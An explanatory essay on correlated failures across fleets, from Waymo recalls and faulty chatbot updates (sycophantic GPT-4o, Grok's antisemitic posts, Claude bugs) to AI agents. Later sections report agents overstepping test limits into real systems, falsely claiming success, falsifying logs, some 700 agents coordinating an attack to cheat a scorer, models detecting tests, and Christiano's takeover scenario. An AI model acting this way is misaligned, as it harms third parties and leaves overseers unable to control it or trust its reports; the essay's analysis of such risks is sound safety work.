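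The June update may still have helped. Cars entered closed lanes at about the same pace before and after it, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, and the fleet later grew. Measuring any improvement would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered and avoided in each period.

Waymo had a repair ready sooner for its other November recall. A car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

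### The operators' case

Operators argue that their cars are already safer than human drivers. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure that Rivers reports from September 2026. Tony Han, the founder of the Chinese operator WeRide, is more cautious and expects driverless cars to be ten times safer than people within a decade but probably never completely safe.

If Waymo's figure is right, its cars would have five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Shared failures would have to cause another 95 before the cars were as dangerous as people. There were no reported injuries from the stopped cars in Wuhan, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway entries in its November recall.

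But the figure comes from the company, and a count of crashes leaves out other harm, such as an ambulance arriving late. The figure is also an average over past driving, so it is weak evidence about a rare event that could affect every car at once. Individual crashes remain a concern too, and federal investigators are examining one from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

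The operators also argue that one correction improves every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Waymo installed its June remedy in 3,871 cars within two weeks. But the correction has to work, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus update had failed, because most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

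Withdrawing a fleet from a dangerous situation is easier than making it handle that situation safely. Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways without first finding out why they misread closed lanes, and the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Nobody could take every human driver who might make the same mistake off the freeways.

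## Faulty updates to language models

Waymo could count the cars that drove into closed lanes because each entry was plainly a mistake, but it is much harder to notice when a chatbot starts to flatter people or gets slightly worse at programming. Several times since April 2025, a company has changed a language model used by millions of people, or the software around it, and made its answers worse. The servers kept running each time, and the companies took between 16 hours and several months to fix the problem.

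### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,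 which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The finished model also scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

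OpenAI relied on the figures despite the testers' unease. But the trial with users was weak evidence, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause the fault. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, because it checked new rules against the definition that contained the error.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Nobody had to repair a computer, but the rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed.

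### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that supplied Grok's instructions. For the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", Maginative reported.

xAI blamed outdated code that the update had brought into use. It told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, described Grok as having become "susceptible to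 existing X user posts". The update reached Grok as a whole, but its effect on a reply depended partly on what people had written above it.

This may not be the full cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had earlier, over the 4 July weekend, added a public instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk also wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the model had already learned the hateful material in training, and the instructions only triggered it. Removing them would then stop the posts but leave the underlying defect in the model.

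xAI removed the outdated code and reorganised the system around it. The company had promised better controls before. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it would prevent anyone from changing the instructions without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether tests before either update had shown signs of antisemitism.

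### Three overlapping faults in Claude

OpenAI and xAI could not have missed their faults for long, but Anthropic took weeks to find three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each one.

**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent many more to the wrong place, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during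 this period had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and caused obvious mistakes in some computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random, usually from among the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper defect in a fast method for finding the most probable words. The method occasionally gave completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together. The fault could also appear or disappear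 when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

Anthropic had tried its changes on a small canary group first, but its tests did not pick up the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake later in the same answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Because the faults had different symptoms on different servers, the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

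Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which limited the damage but made it harder to diagnose. The corrupted text and missing words came only from the Google chips, but engineers had to make sense of complaints about several different systems. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether this flexibility was worth the trouble, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

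### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, Anthropic had another set of three overlapping problems, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what had:

| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks for less time by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Claude Code discards old reasoning after a long break | 26 March | 10 April |
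| New instructions demand shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic shortened the thinking time deliberately. At the previous setting, Claude Code sometimes took so long that it seemed to have frozen, and Anthropic's tests showed only a slight loss of quality at the lower setting. Users could change it back, but most did not, and many complained that the tool had become less intelligent.

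The discarded reasoning was a true defect. Claude Code keeps a record of why it has taken each step. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete the older parts of this record only once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program deleted them at every later turn in the session. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The defect also seems to have made customers reach their usage limits faster.

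The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The staff were running a slightly different version, and two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. Engineers searched for more than a week before they found the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it was given all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

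The instructions for shorter replies limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests showed no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop.

Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

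### A fault that passed from one model to the next

OpenAI's models developed a harmless fault that a rollback could not have fully removed. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase did not seem alarming, but it grew in later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

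The goblins also became more common without that personality, although the reward applied only to it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread through training, partly because it used text written by its models as training examples. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and had the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

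AT&T's engineers could be sure that software written before the faulty `break` did not contain it, but developers cannot be as sure that a model trained on another model's writing is free of a given fault. A more harmful habit could spread in the same way, and if nobody noticed it for several versions, developers might have no recent version without it to restore.

### How the cases compare

| | Time to full reach | Time to find the cause | Time to repair | Share affected | Cost |
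|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 1–2 days | about a week | 5 days | all GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | no figure |
| Grok, July 2025 | not published | 4 days or less | 16 hours | not published | no figure; Turkey blocked some content |
| Claude, August 2025 | 26 days | about 30 days | 44 days | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at worst | no figure |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | not published | 15 days or less | 47 days for all three changes | not published | cancelled subscriptions, reset limits |
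| Goblins, November 2025 | several months | 4 to 6 months | still in GPT-5.5 | two-thirds of cases in 2.5% of responses | negligible |

The figures for Claude in 2025 are for the misrouted requests, the fault that lasted longest. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but took another two weeks to deploy the fix everywhere.

The fault in Grok was the most offensive and was repaired the fastest. Anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's posts, but a Claude Code user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the tool had changed or the task was hard.

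### Why a gradual release can miss the fault

Engineers have no crashes to count, so they have to judge a canary by the quality of its answers. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so even one that is working properly sometimes gives a bad answer to a question it usually gets right.

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers its score to 77%. If testers ask each version 200 questions, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. They would need to ask each version about 1,500 questions for the drop to be twice the standard deviation. Using the same questions for both versions would reduce this number somewhat.

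A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. Suppose users mark 2% of normal answers as bad and 4% of answers from misconfigured servers. If 0.8% of requests reach those servers, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.016%, and an analyst would need about six million answers from before the fault and as many from after it to see the rise clearly. If 16% of requests reach them, the rate rises to 2.32%, and about 16,500 answers from each period are enough. This may be partly why Anthropic struggled to distinguish the first complaints from ordinary variation. Comparing the servers with one another would have worked far better than monitoring the overall rate.

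More data can make a company more confident in releasing a worse model, as the sycophantic GPT-4o shows. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's answers and 82% of the new version's, because the new one flatters them. With 1,000 ratings of each, the difference might be luck, but with 100,000 it is clearly real, even though the new model is worse. A longer bake time does not help if engineers watch the same measure throughout.

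Complaints were more useful than ratings because users could say what was wrong with an answer, not just whether they liked it. Anthropic credited its repairs in 2026 to people who sent detailed reports or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. But a company that waits for complaints finds a fault only after it has reached the public, and people are less likely to complain about flattery than about bad code.

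### Changes to the release process

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to those it runs before a release. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial with users looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

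In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). So the company will sometimes stop a launch, but a major new model gets far more scrutiny than a routine update like the one in April 2025.

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also began checking new releases for unexpected characters. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. His criticism was fair in the case of the missing words, because a unit test of that step could compare the fast method with an exact one without judging whole answers. Anthropic switched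 to the exact method, accepting a small loss of speed.

These measures did not prevent the problems of 2026, which arose in Claude Code rather than in the servers. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also promised to observe changes that might make Claude less capable for a trial period and to release them gradually. Even broad tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

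## How far the cases apply to AI agents that pursue goals

The faulty updates to ChatGPT, Grok and Claude mostly made their answers worse, and a reader could reject a bad answer. An AI agent also sends messages, changes files and spends money, often with nobody checking each step. Older software failures give some idea of what could happen if many agents went wrong together. But agents differ from telephone switches and office computers in at least six ways, some of which make a mass failure less likely.

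### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

In 2019 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described a scenario he called a "correlated automation failure". In it, AI systems run much of the economy, the law and the armed forces. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few of them into situations unlike anything in their training, and they start to fail. Those failures make conditions stranger for the rest, until so many have failed that people cannot regain control.

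The scenario rests on three premises:

- People hand over so much important work that they can no longer manage without the systems.
- Training produces some systems that seek influence. Developers keep the versions that score well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to score well, so tests cannot easily distinguish it from one that simply does its job.
- These systems change their behaviour at about the same time, when a crisis makes defiance more rewarding than cooperation.

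Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explained why the change might be simultaneous. While a takeover is impossible, every such system does best by behaving well, because people or other AI systems would stop it. Once a takeover becomes possible, it becomes possible for all of them, and each has reason to join if it expects the others to, as in a coup. The systems would share a latent defect, triggered in all of them by the same opportunity. Christiano thought such outcomes fairly plausible, putting their probability in the "tens of percent". In 2019 he had expected people would most likely avoid a catastrophe.

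One objection is that the systems might not coordinate, because those with the most influence would also have the most to lose and might police one another. Simultaneous coups by all the world's leaders are possible, a critic pointed out, but that does not make them likely. A defender replied that many Chinese military commanders did become warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century, without any strong agreement among them. Another critic found the scenario too vague because it leaves out what the failing systems would do and which shocks people could recover from. Others expected weaker systems to act too early and give people a warning. Christiano worried that people would correct the small failures so well that no medium-sized one would ever alarm them.

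The older cases show that a society can come to depend on machines with a shared defect, and that failures can cascade. They are no evidence for the scenario's second premise, that AI agents seek influence, because the machines involved, such as telephone switches, did not seek it.

Other researchers make a more modest comparison that does not need that premise, only a fault in a model that many agents share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likens networks of AI agents to power grids and financial markets, where trouble in one part can bring down the rest. It recommends updating models gradually, using a variety of models and monitoring for agents that behave alike. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a bad model update and a sabotaged software package alike, as shocks that make every agent's judgement worse at once.

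### Faulty agents keep working

Unlike a crashed computer, a faulty agent may keep working towards the wrong result and then report success. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 16 models, with and without added hazards such as software faults and malicious instructions. Without the hazards, the agents gave up in 0.2% of runs and falsely claimed success in 27%. With several hazards at once, they gave up in 0.5% and falsely claimed success in 61%. Because the researchers planted the hazards, the 61% figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

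The damage then depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. If 10,000 agents each finish 20 tasks a day, a fault that spoils 1% of tasks will spoil 2,000 a day, or 60,000 if nobody notices for a month. A fault that crashed all 10,000 agents would disrupt more tasks in the first hour, but engineers would know about it within minutes.

Stopping is not always safer than continuing to run. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco by stopping. An agent that is still running can also receive a corrected model, unlike a computer that keeps crashing.

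Ordinary software can also fail silently. The screening program in Sheffield gave pregnant women wrong results for four months after the Y2K rollover. Such failures are unusual in ordinary software, but they may be the normal way for agents to fail.

### Rollback and the actions already taken

Rolling back to an earlier model does not undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not reverse decisions people had already made on its advice, and an agent may carry out such decisions itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic could tell the organisations what had happened, but changing the model would not have undone the access.

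*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm. In one of its examples, many agents share a model and can all change and release a company's software. The paper proposes removing the permission to take destructive actions, or giving it to only some of the agents.

Many actions on a computer are easy to reverse. Programmers keep old versions of their code, and office programs often store deleted files for weeks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests building more tools that can undo what agents do. Earlier software failures also caused harm that a later fix could not undo, such as the deaths in the MCAS crashes.

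Undoing an action gets harder once other people have relied on it. If an agent orders the wrong part, the company can probably cancel the order an hour later. After a month, the supplier may have delivered the part and a factory may have built it into hundreds of machines. A fault that is both silent and widespread is therefore worse than one that is only silent or only widespread, because many actions will need undoing by the time anyone considers a rollback, and fewer of them will still be reversible.

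### Models that suspect a test

A canary release relies on a change affecting the whole fleet the way it affected the first small group. Latent defects such as Azure's leap-day fault have already shown that this can fail. It can also fail when AI models detect signs of a test and behave differently because of them.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, both found such suspicion in late 2026. Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a real choice, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. The result also matters for the public because the publicly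 available Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in an even higher share of its test cases, 96%, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

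These figures do not show how much the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. As cheema complains, Anthropic says almost nothing about what the effect is, or even its direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave more carefully than usual, which would make the results too reassuring. It might also take more risks because it assumes nothing it does is real.

AISI's model was also right, since it was in a test. Interpreting the 96% requires knowing how often the same model suspects a test during real work. If it does so in only 5% of real tasks, it can tell tests from real work, and its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves at work. Tests are a better guide if the figure is 90%, because the model then suspects a test almost as often in real work as in tests.

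A staged rollout avoids part of this problem because its canaries do real work for users. But developers cannot test everything on the public, and some conditions are too rare to arise in a small group. Y2K testers could create the trigger by changing a date, whereas nobody has a list of the situations in which an agent might go wrong. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, the six models that made the fewest false claims of success in ordinary conditions had the six largest increases in such claims when the researchers added hazards. These models had more room to get worse, but their good results in ordinary conditions did not indicate that they would.

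The influence-seeking system that Christiano imagined would pass any canary release, because a few closely watched copies would have no chance of taking control. Such a system may never exist, and this prediction about it would be very hard to disprove by testing.

### Repairs that agents can work around

CrowdStrike's faulty file stayed in place until someone deleted it, but an AI agent blocked from one approach may try another, as developers train it to do when a task is difficult. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in June that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished. It also found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

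If developers try to train a fault away, they may teach the model to hide it. Christiano described an AI system that breaks a server and receives a low score for it. The system might learn not to break servers, or it might learn to keep anyone from giving it a low score when it does. Either lesson would prevent another low score, and he thought it unclear which one a model would learn. If it learned to hide the fault, developers would see fewer failures and might conclude that the repair had worked.

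However, a failure that returns after a repair doesn't prove that the system evaded the repair. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after an update because the first correction was incomplete, and nobody has suggested that deception was involved.

Operators can also make some repairs that no agent can work around, such as replacing a model's weights or switching off its computers, because these do not need the model's cooperation. An agent can evade only the controls that it can reach while it is running, which is a good reason to keep logs, permissions and the off switch on machines that it cannot change.

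Computer security is a better precedent than the AT&T and CrowdStrike accidents for an opponent that adapts. Attackers look for a way round each new defence, so security staff do not assume that blocking one form of a problem has solved it, whereas engineers who repair an accidental fault can usually assume that it is gone.

### Different inputs, shared errors

The differences so far mostly make agents look more dangerous than older software. But copies of a language model work on different tasks for different people, and their output is partly random, so a fault may appear in only some of them.

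In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same model did not do this in the other 34 runs, whereas a conventional program given identical inputs would normally have failed in every run or in none.

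If each run independently had that 21% chance of going wrong, 1,000 runs would produce about 209 failures, with a standard deviation of about 13. There would be practically no chance of every run failing or of none failing. Such a fault is fairly easy to find in advance, since 13 trial runs would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

But randomness only cancels errors that the copies do not share. Suppose an agent's estimate of a price contains a shared error, with a standard deviation of 3, and a private error, with a standard deviation of 4. One agent's total error then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the average of N agents it is

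√(3² + 4²/N),

which is 3.0003 for 10,000 agents. Adding copies removes almost all of the private error and none of the shared error.

Experiments suggest that AI agents share a large part of their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two copies of one model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with 14.6% if their failures had been independent. The effect also appeared when the copies never saw each other's output. The paper cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a three-agent system, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if errors were independent. More than half of the errors occurred while the agents agreed, so calling in a person only when they disagreed would have missed those errors.

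Working on different inputs also doesn't protect copies from an input they all receive. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, misleading information made the agents fail together, and tracking error, a measure of inaccuracy, was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. Agents doing ordinary tasks may fail at different times for months, then fail together when a false news report or a bad instruction reaches them all at once.

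### Logging and halting hosted models

A company that hosts a model can record what each copy does, stop them all and install another version, though it has no such control over downloaded weights. AISI used similar control over its own tests after Mythos 5 acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of the paused tests about eight weeks after reporting the incident.

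Records also let a company look for past failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four cases of unauthorised access. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

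But the fourth case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. An operator can stop a fleet within minutes only if somebody knows it needs stopping. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic also had to rely on one Claude model to judge others, and that model may have had the same blind spots as the ones it judged.

The monitors may become less useful. They often read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. In June METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in words on hard tasks, so this method would probably work. By December AISI was reporting that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

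A testing institute can also stop work for eight weeks more easily than a hospital or a bank can. If customers had come to depend on an operator's agents, as Christiano's first premise supposes, the operator would face much the same choice as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash. Stopping the agents would certainly cause disruption, while the danger of leaving them running would be uncertain.

### MCAS, the closest older case

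In most of the older failures, machines stopped or lost contact with one another. MCAS instead kept acting on a false sensor reading and pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. It repeated the action only because the reading had not changed, and had no aim of defeating the pilots. An agent could similarly work against its operators without wanting power, if it misunderstood the situation and treated their corrections as obstacles to its task.

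The known misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 looks more like the MCAS failures than like a bid for power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents it found overreaching did so to complete a task. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems. Claude acted on that false statement much as MCAS acted on false readings from the 737's faulty vane.

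However, false information does not explain every case. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs.

An agent may be harder to stop than MCAS, which followed one fixed rule and moved one part of the aircraft. A crew could stop MCAS completely by cutting power to the motor, but an agent can choose among many actions, so blocking one may not stop it. However, an operator can explain to an agent that its information is wrong, which no pilot could do with MCAS.

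Each faulty vane affected only one aircraft, so the two crashes came months apart. If false information came from a shared instruction or a model update, all the AI agents would receive it at once.

### Hundreds of OpenAI agents in one attack

The clearest evidence that many agents can take part in the same harmful action comes from July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task.

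A shared defect alone cannot explain the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours joined. Many appear to have joined because others asked for help or had found something useful.

Contact may not be the whole explanation either, because many of the agents that found the board had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for a way to cheat. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the messages to randomly chosen agents in a closed simulation and comparing them with agents that saw none.

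The attack spread through messages, like the cascade at AT&T, but the agents used these messages to share discoveries and assign work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. This weakens the objection that AI systems would lack the coordination for a joint failure, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days without anyone telling them to. It lends little support to the idea that AI agents seek influence, because these agents were trying to get a passing score.

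A false belief also played a part, as with MCAS. The agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their joint effort went into getting round this check, which OpenAI had not built.

METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied a period that OpenAI chose, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR examined, so an operator cannot fully trust an agent's log. The attackers were also copies of more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the main model involved was an unreleased one from OpenAI.

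### The bias in choosing famous failures

Cases such as AT&T, the 737 MAX and CrowdStrike are well known because they went badly wrong, and few people write about updates that worked. These cases therefore show that identical copies can fail together and how it happens, but not how often.

Suppose a company releases three updates a day for ten years, or 10,950 in all, and one of them causes a disaster. The obvious estimate of the risk is about 1 in 11,000 per update, but because there was only one disaster, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 430,000. Even this rough estimate can't be made from the disaster alone, because it requires knowing how many updates the company released.

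Any such rate also depends on what one counts as an opportunity to fail, as the searches for misbehaving Claude models show:

| What the investigators examined | Cases found | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of one hacking test, with internet access | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 test transcripts with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

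The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first counts any action beyond the limits of the test and the others count only unauthorised access to real systems, but most of the difference probably comes from the situations examined. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from agents that had no internet connection and so could not have harmed anyone outside. The first row is more relevant to a company that plans to give agents hard tasks and internet access, while the last is somewhat reassuring for one whose agents only draft letters.

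Famous cases can also make the danger look smaller than it is. They leave out failures that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet. They also leave out any failure too large to recover from, since nobody would be able to write it up. So although engineers eventually repaired every fleet in the record, this is weak evidence against Christiano's scenario.

A fairer sample would include every failure above a fixed size, famous or not. The congressional auditors' survey of American telephone outages in 1990 and 1991 came close to this. It is better evidence that software failures affect unusually many customers than any single disaster is, but it did not count the updates that caused no outage.
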